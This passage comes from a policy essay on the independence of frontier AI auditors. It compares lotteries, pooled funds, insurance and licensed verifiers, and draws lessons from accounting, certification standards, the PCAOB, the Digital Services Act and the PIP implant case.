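A public body also has its own interests. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, describes a dispute in which the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model on national-security grounds and showed almost none of its evidence. An official who could choose auditors might send a hostile one to a company in such a dispute, or a friendly one to a company the government favours. A lottery run by the public body would avoid much of this problem,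 which is one reason to prefer Gujarat's software to an official's judgement.

### A levy or pooled fund

Developers could also pay into a common fund that selects and pays the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund to which each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for a leading company in mid-2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for auditors and give them a protected way to report interference.

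The proposed sums seem realistic. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits of frontier AI, was trying to raise $13 million to employ 14 people for two years. At that cost per person, $10 million would pay for about 20 people for a year. Audits that need expensive computing or high-security facilities would cost more per person, but a few developers contributing at the proposed rate could still support a small profession.

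Pooling weakens the link between a critical report and the auditor's income, but a voluntary pool doesn't remove it. Suppose five developers fund the budget equally, and one leaves after an unfavorable report. The fund loses 20% of its money, and its managers may choose a less critical assessor next time to avoid losing another member. The developers might also agree among themselves that the fund had become too strict. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, should convene the founding members and provide the initial funding, which would give the industry influence while the fund's rules were being written.

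A compulsory levy would prevent companies from leaving the fund, and the law could also set how the fund appoints its managers. The levy would need a rate that developers couldn't easily lobby down after a year of critical audits. Philanthropic money avoids dependence on the developers, but Koivula and Tlaie consider it too small and unpredictable to support the whole field. Donors can also have interests of their own. AVERI's funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, which would both like to see more independent assessment, and current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated to it.

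Anthropic (2026) supports versions of several of these ideas in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of recommendations for governments published in June. It suggests paying evaluators with government money or pooled funding, possibly through a common industry fund. It also warns of "evaluator shopping" and proposes that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning. Highly rated evaluators could then be randomly assigned to developers, "particularly in high-stakes cases".

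Anthropic would lose some control over its own audits under this proposal, which makes its support more credible. But Anthropic only suggests the stronger measures. It wants the law to require each developer to regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in that developer. If a legislature enacted that requirement and left the funding and the lottery for later, developers would still choose their auditors.

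### Insurers commission the assessment

In an essay for AI Frontiers, the Institute for Law and AI proposes mandatory liability insurance for AI developers as an alternative to verifiers that developers select and pay. Developers would still bear the cost through their premiums, but the insurer would choose the assessor. The insurer has a reason to want an accurate assessment, since it would lose money if it underestimated the risk.

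Insurers have done similar work before. Koivula and Tlaie recount that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, as Germany's technical inspection organisations are called. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give the older example of a fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

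LawAI, as the institute is also known, explains that lower risks let an insurer offer cheaper cover and win customers from competitors. Once the insurer has sold a policy, any further reduction in risk saves it money, so it has reason to monitor the customer and ask for improvements. Car insurers do this with safety training and devices that record how people drive.

Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to measure and small enough to pay, and an AI catastrophe is neither. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, judges generative AI against nine criteria that insurers use for new risks. Generative AI fails three outright, because nobody knows how large the losses could be or how often they will happen, and insurers can't see how their customers use and control AI. Insurers also normally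 count on most of their customers not having an accident at the same time, but thousands of businesses rely on the same few AI models, so many losses could happen at once.

The available insurance cover is small compared with the possible damage. Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS, and OpenAI has reportedly been able to get only about $300 million of cover. If better safeguards reduced the yearly chance of a $50 billion catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%, society's expected losses would fall by $450 million a year. An insurer whose payouts are capped at $300 million would save only $2.7 million a year, so it might not pay for a thorough audit or insist on expensive safeguards.

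CSIS suggests the federal government prepare to cover catastrophic losses above what the private market can absorb, as it does for nuclear power. That might make insurance available again, but it would not by itself improve insurers' incentives, since taxpayers would pay for the worst outcomes. The government would have to attach its own audit requirements to the guarantee.

Insurers have also been withdrawing cover for AI. CSIS cites a report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* mentions new standard exclusion forms that took effect in January 2026. One exception CSIS notes is Munich Re, which insures an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. If a law required insurance and no insurer offered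 enough of it, the law would either stop frontier development or push legislators to reduce the required cover until it had little effect.

Even a large insurance market might not produce good audits. The market for insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and CSIS argues that insurers learned to price risks without ever building a system for verifying their policyholders' security. For AI, CSIS proposes, in part, that governments license independent verifiers whose findings insurers could use. On this view, insurers would be customers for AI audits but could not replace the auditors, so somebody would still have to decide who chose the verifiers.

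Insurance looks more useful for smaller and more common harms, such as an AI agent leaking customer data. Insurers would see enough claims to learn which auditors were reliable. They could refuse reports from lenient auditors, which would give developers a reason to choose stricter ones.

### Competing licensed verifiers

Hadfield and Fathom want a market of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess AI developers or systems. The government would set the acceptable level of risk, and the IVOs would compete to develop the best ways to check whether an AI system meets that standard.

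Hadfield mainly argues that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. She thinks a licensed market would attract investment and talented people to this work, which now depends on a few small organisations. She doesn't think just paying a government centre to run tests would build the science quickly enough. Fathom adds that a licensed market separates the company that builds a system from the body that tests it and the government that sets the standard.

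These are good arguments for having several private verifiers, but they don't show that developers should choose among them. As AI Frontiers objects, an IVO that developers choose and pay has a financial reason to relax its standards. Competition could strengthen that incentive. In the $5 million example, a critical report reduced the auditor's chance of keeping the client from 90% to 50%. If new competitors made the auditor easier to replace, and its chance after a critical report fell to 30%, the gain from leniency would rise from $2 million to $3 million.

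Licensing would exclude IVOs that invented results, as many auditors did in Gujarat, because an IVO that broke the government's minimum standard would lose its licence. But several licensed IVOs could all meet that standard while interpreting "acceptable risk" differently, and a developer could learn which was the most lenient. In some versions of the model, certification also protects a developer from certain lawsuits, which gives the developer even more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

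Fathom, which says it takes no corporate donations, accepts part of this criticism. It wants verification to be mandatory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. It concedes that a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier "more naturally than the mandatory one". It also criticises OpenAI's version for letting developers hire auditors without requiring government licensing or safeguards for the auditors' financial independence.

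IVOs could compete for licences and good ratings from the regulator instead of for developers' favour. A lottery could assign them to developers, with better-rated IVOs getting more work. IVOs would still have a reason to invent better tests. The lottery would be harder to introduce in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that couldn't choose its verifier might not take part.

### Too few auditors for a lottery

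Random assignment requires enough auditors to choose from. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms worked at the plants, and more of them wanted to join the new system than were needed. For frontier AI, Hadfield says that a few small organisations, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, do the strongest independent work, and that they depend on whatever access they can negotiate with developers.

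If those three were the whole list, each auditor would know that it would draw the same developer about once every three years. Conflicts of interest would shorten the list further. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors may recruit from AI companies, and that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time. If one of the three had such a conflict and another was already busy, the lottery would have only one auditor to choose from. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence tells Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" because the field is so undeveloped.

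Back-checks need even more people. In Gujarat, the colleges that did them never directly audited the plants in the experiment, so they had no clients there to protect. If three AI auditors checked each other's work, each would have a reason to be lenient, since the auditor it reviewed might later review it. A government institute could do the back-checks instead if it had the staff and the access. Anthropic suggests that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or even replace the private evaluators.

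A scheme could begin with the parts that need the fewest auditors. A levy could pay even a single auditor, and a public body could make the first assignments and publish its reasons until there were enough auditors for a lottery. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where a client's business takes a long time to learn, as a frontier developer's probably does. Guaranteed work at a fair price might also persuade more organisations to audit frontier developers, though in Gujarat the better terms seem to have attracted only auditors who were already certified.

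## Rules and supervision for the auditors themselves

Until there are enough auditors to assign them by lottery, frontier developers will probably keep choosing and paying most of the firms that audit them. Clients already pay their own product certifiers, accountants and, in the case of large online platforms, auditors. Lawmakers and standards bodies have mostly allowed clients to keep paying, but have restricted what else an auditor may sell and how long it may serve one client. Sometimes they also have its work inspected.

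### What the international standards forbid

In its 2011 standard for bodies that certify management systems, ISO/IEC acknowledged that payment by the client is "a potential threat to impartiality". The standard also lists a threat to replace the auditor as a form of intimidation. A new edition, ISO/IEC 17021-1, replaced it in 2015, but clients still choose and pay their certifiers. ISO/IEC 17065 covers bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001.

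ISO/IEC 17065 has its own version of the non-use rule, which IECEx's *Check List for Certification Bodies* (2014) reproduces for its scheme certifying equipment for explosive atmospheres. Neither a certifier nor any company it controls may design, make, install, distribute or maintain the products that the certifier certifies. The standard does not forbid the certifier's parent company from making those products, but the parent's staff may not help run the certifier or take part in its decisions. A developer could therefore try to certify its own models through a subsidiary with separate staff, though it would have to show that the subsidiary was impartial.

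Certifiers also may not sell consultancy to their clients, but the two main standards define consultancy differently. In ISO/IEC 17065, it means taking part in designing, making, installing, maintaining or distributing the product. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditors, says other kinds of advice are "not strictly prohibited" if the certifier assesses the risk to its impartiality. ISO/IEC 17021-1 is stricter and bans certifiers from giving anyone advice on management systems. Italy's accreditor, ACCREDIA (2019), applies the ban even to types of management system that the certifier is not accredited to certify.

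ISO/IEC 42006 widens the ban for AI. According to NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditor, a certifier may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "inspection". During an audit, it may point out possible improvements but may not recommend specific solutions.

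A ban on consulting would be awkward for some AI evaluators. An organisation that finds a way around a model's safeguards and then helps the developer repair them is giving advice that the standard forbids certifiers to give. That help may improve safety more than a certificate would. A scheme with a strict ban would need to let other organisations do the repair work, and there may not be many that can.

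Under the standards, a person who has advised a client can normally audit it two years later, and a certifier that carried out the client's internal audits can certify it after the same interval. The line between advice and conversation is less exact. Standards Malaysia's *Relationship Between Certification Bodies and Consultancy* (2020) counts a training course as consultancy if it provides company-specific solutions, but exempts "quick, off-the-cuff responses" to casual questions. An evaluator who talks to a developer's engineers every day could give a lot of advice through such responses.

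Some obvious conflicts have no specific rule. European Accreditation (2017) considers a salesman who signs up a client, is then put in charge of its audit, and earns an extra €500 if the audit goes well. No clause in ISO/IEC 17021 specifically stops a salesman from auditing clients he brought in, so the certifier must handle the case under its general duty to be impartial. ACCREDIA accepts a certifier with only one client if the certifier manages the risk, and suggests closer surveillance. An AI auditor that depended entirely on one developer could therefore be accredited if it managed that risk.

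### The person who decides and the committee that watches

Under ISO/IEC 17065, people who took no part in evaluating a product must review the results and decide whether to grant the certificate. The same person may both review and decide.

In an AI audit, a team that had spent months with a developer would hand its evidence to a colleague who had not worked with that developer. The colleague might be less inclined to see things as the developer does, but would still work for a firm that wants to keep the developer as a client.

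A product certifier must also have a "mechanism for safeguarding its impartiality", often a committee. The committee's members might include clients, their customers, regulators and consumer groups, and no single interest may dominate. The certifier must give them all the information they need. If management rejects their advice, they have the right to act on their own, for example by informing the authorities or the accreditor.

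This right could be valuable in AI, where few outsiders see an auditor's work. However, the certifier identifies and invites the interested parties, so it could choose undemanding ones. The rules for management-system certifiers have also become looser. The 2011 edition had a section on a committee for safeguarding impartiality, while the 2015 edition mentions a committee only as one way of consulting interested parties.

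### Accreditors and their fees

A certifier that breaks these rules can lose its accreditation. In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certifiers in this field. Certifiers pay their accreditor, and ANAB's fee schedule includes this programme. Accreditors therefore face the same payment problem as certifiers, because an accreditor that removes a certifier loses a customer.

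EU law reduces the danger by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which may not seek a profit or compete with other accreditors. Certifiers in Europe must normally use the one in their own country. Certifiers elsewhere may have more choice. BSI (2026), a British certifier, announced in March that it held accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from American, British and Dutch accreditors. BSI probably gets more scrutiny from having three accreditors, but a weaker certifier could use the same freedom to look for a lenient accreditor.

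Accreditors also evaluate one another under international recognition agreements. The International Accreditation Forum ran the agreement for accreditors of certifiers until it ceased operations on 1 January 2026, and a new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, has taken over. These checks are still new for AI. IAF (2025) reported that Canada's accreditor approved its first certifier of AI management systems against a draft of ISO/IEC 42006, then began moving that certifier to the final version.

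Accreditors also struggle to see where a certifier's money comes from. ACCREDIA's assessors can read a certifier's balance sheet and invoices but have no power to conduct a financial audit. ACCREDIA says it is "almost impossible" to learn from the accounts what other services a certifier has sold. A consulting ban thus relies heavily on certifiers to disclose their own conflicts. An AI law could require both the auditor and the developer to report every payment between them, so a supervisor could compare the two lists.

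### Sarbanes-Oxley and the accountants

In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling several services to the listed companies they audit. These include bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. An auditor may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves it beforehand.

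The Act also made this committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor. The company still pays, but the executives whose accounts are being audited can no longer formally dismiss the auditor. An AI law could give a developer's independent directors the same job. This would help most where those directors are willing to disagree with the chief executive.

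The evidence that selling other services corrupts audits is weaker than the Enron figures suggest. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no significant link between the fees for such services and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might go out of business. The Indian credit-rating agencies described earlier, however, gave better ratings to clients that bought other services. Perhaps the results differ because accountants had more to fear from lawsuits than the rating agencies did, or because the effect in accounting was too small or too well hidden to detect.

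### Inspection by the audit board

Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under the SEC's supervision. Each year it inspects every firm that audits more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some audits, often risky ones, and check whether the evidence in the auditor's working papers supports the opinion. They do not normally repeat the audit, so an inspection is less direct than a back-check. The board publishes the failures it finds in individual audits, but keeps criticism of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

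Some of the best evidence on inspection comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. The board could inspect auditors in some countries, while others, including China for many years, kept its inspectors out. Lamoreaux (2016) found that auditors open to inspection gave more warnings that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls than auditors who were not, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation. The two groups had not differed noticeably before inspections began.

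Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used the staggered introduction of inspections within the United States and found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after the inspections started, which suggests that investors found the figures more credible. Neither study randomly assigned inspections or directly measured whether an audit was right, but they used different methods and their results point in the same direction.

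The board found serious deficiencies in 20% of the Big Four audits it inspected in 2024, down from 26% the year before. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, reports further improvement at the six largest firms. Audits may be improving, but the deficiency rate also depends on which audits the inspectors choose and how strict they are.

Firms can also cheat if they know what the inspectors will look at. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle SEC charges that included using stolen information about the board's inspection plans. Former board employees had brought some of that information when they joined the firm. The same could easily happen in AI, where a supervisor, its auditors and the developers would all recruit from the same small group of specialists.

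### The audit board in 2026

Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so neither they nor the audit firms can punish it by withholding money. The government can still weaken it by cutting its budget. *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the SEC, which Atkins chairs, approved a budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. The fee fell by 18.4% to $306 million. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending* (Thomson Reuters, 2026) adds that the board chair's pay fell by 52%, to about $323,000. Atkins describes the budget as a first step in returning the board to its "core mission".

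Ho (2026), in *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*, reports that Atkins also pushed out the board's previous chair in July 2025 and that the SEC chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired Ernst & Young partner, as the new chair. SEC chairs under both parties have removed the board's leader. Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* explains that a 2010 Supreme Court decision lets the SEC remove board members without cause, and that the Biden administration's SEC chair also dismissed the board's head.

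Logothetis wants inspectors to make more use of the audit firms' own assessments of which clients are risky. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) notes that this could let the board inspect more audits. The firms know their clients well, so inspectors could find problems faster, but the approach also gives the firms some influence over where inspectors look. In July the board named twelve people to a council on modernising inspections.

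By late August the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In September it voted to relax its standard for audit firms' internal quality control (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB relaxes QC 1000 quality control standard*). It is too early to know whether audits will get worse. Some of the old requirements may have cost more than they were worth, but most of the changes reduce either the board's resources or the demands on the firms it supervises.

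The board is nevertheless a popular model for AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need final government approval for its standards. The paper also proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. Many of its contributors work for organisations that assess AI, so they are asking for supervision of their own field, though that supervision would also make their reports easier to sell. A legislature that adopted the idea could set the supervisor's funding by formula, which would make the funding harder to cut quietly.

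### Changing the person or the firm

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. EU law normally requires a listed company to change its audit firm after ten years, although countries can allow longer if the company invites competing bids.

Evidence on whether changing the audit partner improves audits is mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used Chinese data on how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been more careful because a successor was about to look through the files. But Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), using confidential data from the US audit board, found little sign that a new partner improved audits.

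Changing the whole audit firm looks less promising than changing the people within it. Cameran and colleagues (2015) examined Italy, which had for decades required companies to change firms periodically. Outgoing auditors charged about 7% more than usual in their final year without doing a noticeably better audit, and quality appeared to be lower in the first three years under the new firm. A new AI auditor would probably need time to learn a developer's systems too. Changing the people costs less and still brings in someone who did not make last year's decisions.

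### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU applies rules like these to a business closer to AI. Very large online platforms and search engines must assess the risks their services pose to society and, as the law firm Cooley notes, undergo independent audits. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires an audit every year at the platform's expense, and the platform chooses the auditor. The auditor may not:

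- sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit;
- audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row;
- accept a fee that depends on the result.

The third rule expressly forbids the kind of bonus that European Accreditation had to address under a general duty. The ten-year limit is generous, however, and a platform can replace a critical auditor long before the limit is reached.

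The first platforms published their audits in late 2024, and large accounting firms had done much of the work. Many platforms received a negative finding on at least one duty, which is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Auditors were therefore willing to criticise clients that paid them. This is encouraging, but nobody repeated the audits, so we cannot tell how many problems the auditors left out. The Act creates no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect the auditors.

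Auditors struggled more with vague duties, such as taking "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to society. They often relied on benchmarks the platform had defined, much as an AI auditor might rely on a developer's framework. Some also declined to reach a conclusion on duties the European Commission was already investigating, so their reports gave the least information about the duties where compliance was most in doubt.

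### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP breast implants

About 300,000 women worldwide received breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). To sell them in the EU, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a certifier that a national government has designated to assess medical devices. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, and PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland in 1997.

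TÜV Rheinland examined PIP's quality system and the implant's design documents. The documents specified a medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected the company's business records or had the implants examined. PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusually high number of implants were rupturing.

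Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed that it used the wrong gel. The Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, check such records or test devices, but must do whatever is necessary if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The court left the conditions for compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim.

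French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held the company liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court set that reversal aside in 2018. In 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light, an appeal court in Paris again found the company negligent.

The PIP case is poor evidence against the client-pays model. TÜV Rheinland might have missed the fraud even if the French government had paid it, because PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and the procedure did not require them to test an implant. The non-use rule would not have helped either, since TÜV Rheinland did not make implants. The case is better evidence of the risk when a certifier checks documents but never compares them with the product. An AI auditor would repeat the mistake if it read a developer's test reports without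 running the model.

In 2013 the European Commission recommended that notified bodies make surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every three years and test samples. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, makes surprise visits compulsory but requires only one every five years. A lead auditor should generally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. National and EU experts jointly assess the notified bodies, which manufacturers still choose and pay.

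### Penalties for a bad auditor

Removing an auditor's licence is the most severe penalty, and it is hard to use when there are few auditors. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms instead of five, which made regulators wary of destroying another. A regulator of AI auditors would probably be even more wary. The threat is also a weak deterrent if nobody checks the auditor's work, and under Gujarat's old scheme it did not stop auditors from inventing readings.

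A partial ban may be easier to impose. After the German payments company Wirecard collapsed in a huge fraud, Germany's audit regulator fined its auditor, EY, €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years, but let it keep its existing ones. A similar penalty in AI would keep a lenient auditor from taking on new clients without leaving its current ones unaudited.

Civil liability lets people harmed by an auditor seek compensation, and some evidence suggests that it makes auditors more careful. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016) found that US auditors were more likely to warn about struggling clients in states where outsiders could sue them more easily. But compensation can be slow, as the PIP cases show, and a small firm cannot pay for a catastrophe. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, with cover in proportion to the client's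 revenue. A leading developer's auditor could therefore need a very large policy, which would protect victims but might keep small auditors out. Brundage and colleagues propose shielding auditors from some legal risk if the auditors act in good faith and follow best practice.

A scheme can also hold an individual responsible for the audit. Since 2009, the United Kingdom has required lead partners to sign company audit reports in their own names. Carcello and Li (2013) found fewer signs of manipulated earnings afterwards, but also higher audit fees. The United States began naming partners in a public database in 2017, and Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found no clear improvement. A public record may also help companies avoid partners who have criticised other clients.

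### How strong the evidence is

The safeguards below appear roughly in order of the evidence that they make auditors more truthful or careful.

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Outside inspection or back-checks | Fairly strong: the Gujarat experiment, which combined back-checks with other changes, and two studies of the PCAOB |
| Civil liability | Some: a comparison of US states |
| A named individual | Mixed: improvement in the UK, no clear effect in the US |
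| Changing the lead auditor | Mixed: better audits in China, little sign of benefit in the US |
| Limits on other services | Mixed: a clear link in Indian credit ratings, but not in US auditors' warnings |
| A ban on result-dependent fees | Weak: one small experiment found bias even with a flat fee |
| Changing the audit firm | Discouraging: higher costs in Italy and possibly worse audits at first |
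| A separate decision-maker, an impartiality committee, two-year gaps, accreditation | Conventions with no good test of their effect on honesty |

A convention can still be sensible. Having someone outside the audit team make the decision costs little, and it is hard to think of a reason to let consultants certify their own work. The two-year gap is more arbitrary, and an AI scheme might need a longer one for former employees who still own a developer's shares. Accreditation matters more because it is expensive and people may rely on it heavily. It can show that an auditor has qualified staff and proper procedures, but TÜV Rheinland had a government designation, a similar form of approval, throughout the years it certified PIP.

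Inspection is the safeguard with the best evidence behind it, but it is probably also the hardest to provide for AI. The PCAOB can recruit from many thousands of experienced auditors, and frontier AI has no comparable pool. A supervisor of AI auditors could start with a small staff that re-examines one or two audits a year in depth, selected without warning. Developers would have to give the inspectors the same access the auditors had.

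## Access, reporting and other ways auditors depend on developers

A certification body that doubts a dishwasher's energy figures can buy another unit and test it. An auditor of a frontier developer can rarely do the same, because what it most needs to examine is not for sale. Unreleased models run on computers the developer controls, its internal records are confidential, and its staff can speak freely to outsiders only if the company lets them.

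An auditor that takes no fee can therefore still lose money by criticizing a developer. Suppose donors give a non-profit $2 million a year mainly because it has inside access to one developer, and would stop if it lost that access. If publishing a critical report raised the chance of losing access by 40 percentage points, the non-profit would lose $800,000 a year on average. Pooled funding would not remove this risk, because the developer would still control access.

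### What a developer can give or withhold

A developer can influence an unpaid auditor in several ways:

- It can end the auditor's access, narrow it or decline to renew it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, partly because METR, a non-profit that assesses frontier models, has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke.
- It can supply free computing credits, which affect how much an auditor can test. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 1,000, an auditor who runs 300 tasks has about a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With 3,000 tasks, the chance falls to about 5%.
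- It can limit the time for testing. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an on-site review of OpenAI's alignment tests that will last six weeks. An auditor who notices something odd in the fifth week may not have time to find out what it means.
- It can impose confidentiality terms that stop an auditor from describing evidence, or even from mentioning that it had to leave evidence out. The second restriction is worse, because readers then don't know that the report is incomplete.
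- It can reserve a right to edit, delay or veto the report. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible if attackers could exploit a flaw, but a delay can also keep customers from hearing about a problem until it is old news.

Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually set such terms in individual contracts that the public rarely sees. This makes general promises of access hard to judge. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) then set out a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with protocols for matters such as dispute resolution and publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers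 worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of the promise.

### Staff and shared funders

The prospect of a job can influence an auditor as much as a contract can. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published independence conditions called AEF-1. Its checklist covers whether any evaluators simultaneously work for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that it omits recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

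In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a person who assessed Anthropic for METR in autumn 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but METR could still correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks, which is to its credit, but disclosure does not remove the evaluator's incentive to please a prospective employer. In another example, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and then contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered OpenAI and three other developers.

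Friendships also matter and are harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone under audit would normally have to step aside. A rule that strict might leave few people able to assess frontier models, but an audit scheme could at least bar people from assessing a close friend's work.

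A developer may also own part of an assessor. In April 2025, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI because of it. The non-use rule would not bar this either. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

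Auditors can also depend on developers less directly, through shared funders. A donor with a large stake in a developer might also support the non-profit that assesses it. Even if the donor asks for nothing, the non-profit's managers can work out which findings would reduce the value of the donor's shares. According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold such stakes without disclosing them. Requiring major donors to disclose large holdings seems a modest remedy, although some might give elsewhere to keep their finances private.

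### What the main assessors accept

METR is funded mostly by donations and states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier developers or at their direction. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, several foundations, individuals at the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. But METR accepts access and "significant free tokens" from developers. Companies measure and sell the use of their models in units of text called tokens, so free tokens are a form of computing credit.

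In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research says it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to grow into a profession like those in larger industries. It refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and it accepts no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation must not take part in evaluating it.

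Apollo therefore works under the client-pays model. Its norms keep the fee visible and limit hidden favours, but a developer can still hire a different auditor. METR avoids that problem and depends on donors instead. It could reduce its remaining dependence on developers by paying for tokens, though this might use up money it needs for staff, and a developer could still refuse to let it test an unreleased model.

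AVERI's policy is looser than METR's, since AVERI has accepted donations from developers' employees. These donations don't come from the developers themselves, but many employees own shares that could lose value if an audit is harsh.

Taxpayers fund government bodies such as the AI Security Institute, so a developer cannot punish them by withholding a fee. But these bodies have often relied on voluntary agreements to test unreleased models, which gives them some of the same reasons to stay on good terms with developers. The AI Security Institute would also have a conflict of interest if it back-checked METR's work, because it helps to fund METR.

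### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described what an audit with better access might look like. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party work that verifies developers' safety and security claims and evaluates their systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep, secure access to non-public information. Under this definition, auditors can assess developers against regulations and industry best practice as well as the developers' own policies.

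The audit would cover the whole company, including models that only its employees use. Auditors might interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, the training process, governance records and how the company allocates computing power. A few members of the audit team could read particularly sensitive material on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement in addition to financial disclosure and waiting periods. Standard terms would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want researchers to look urgently for payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

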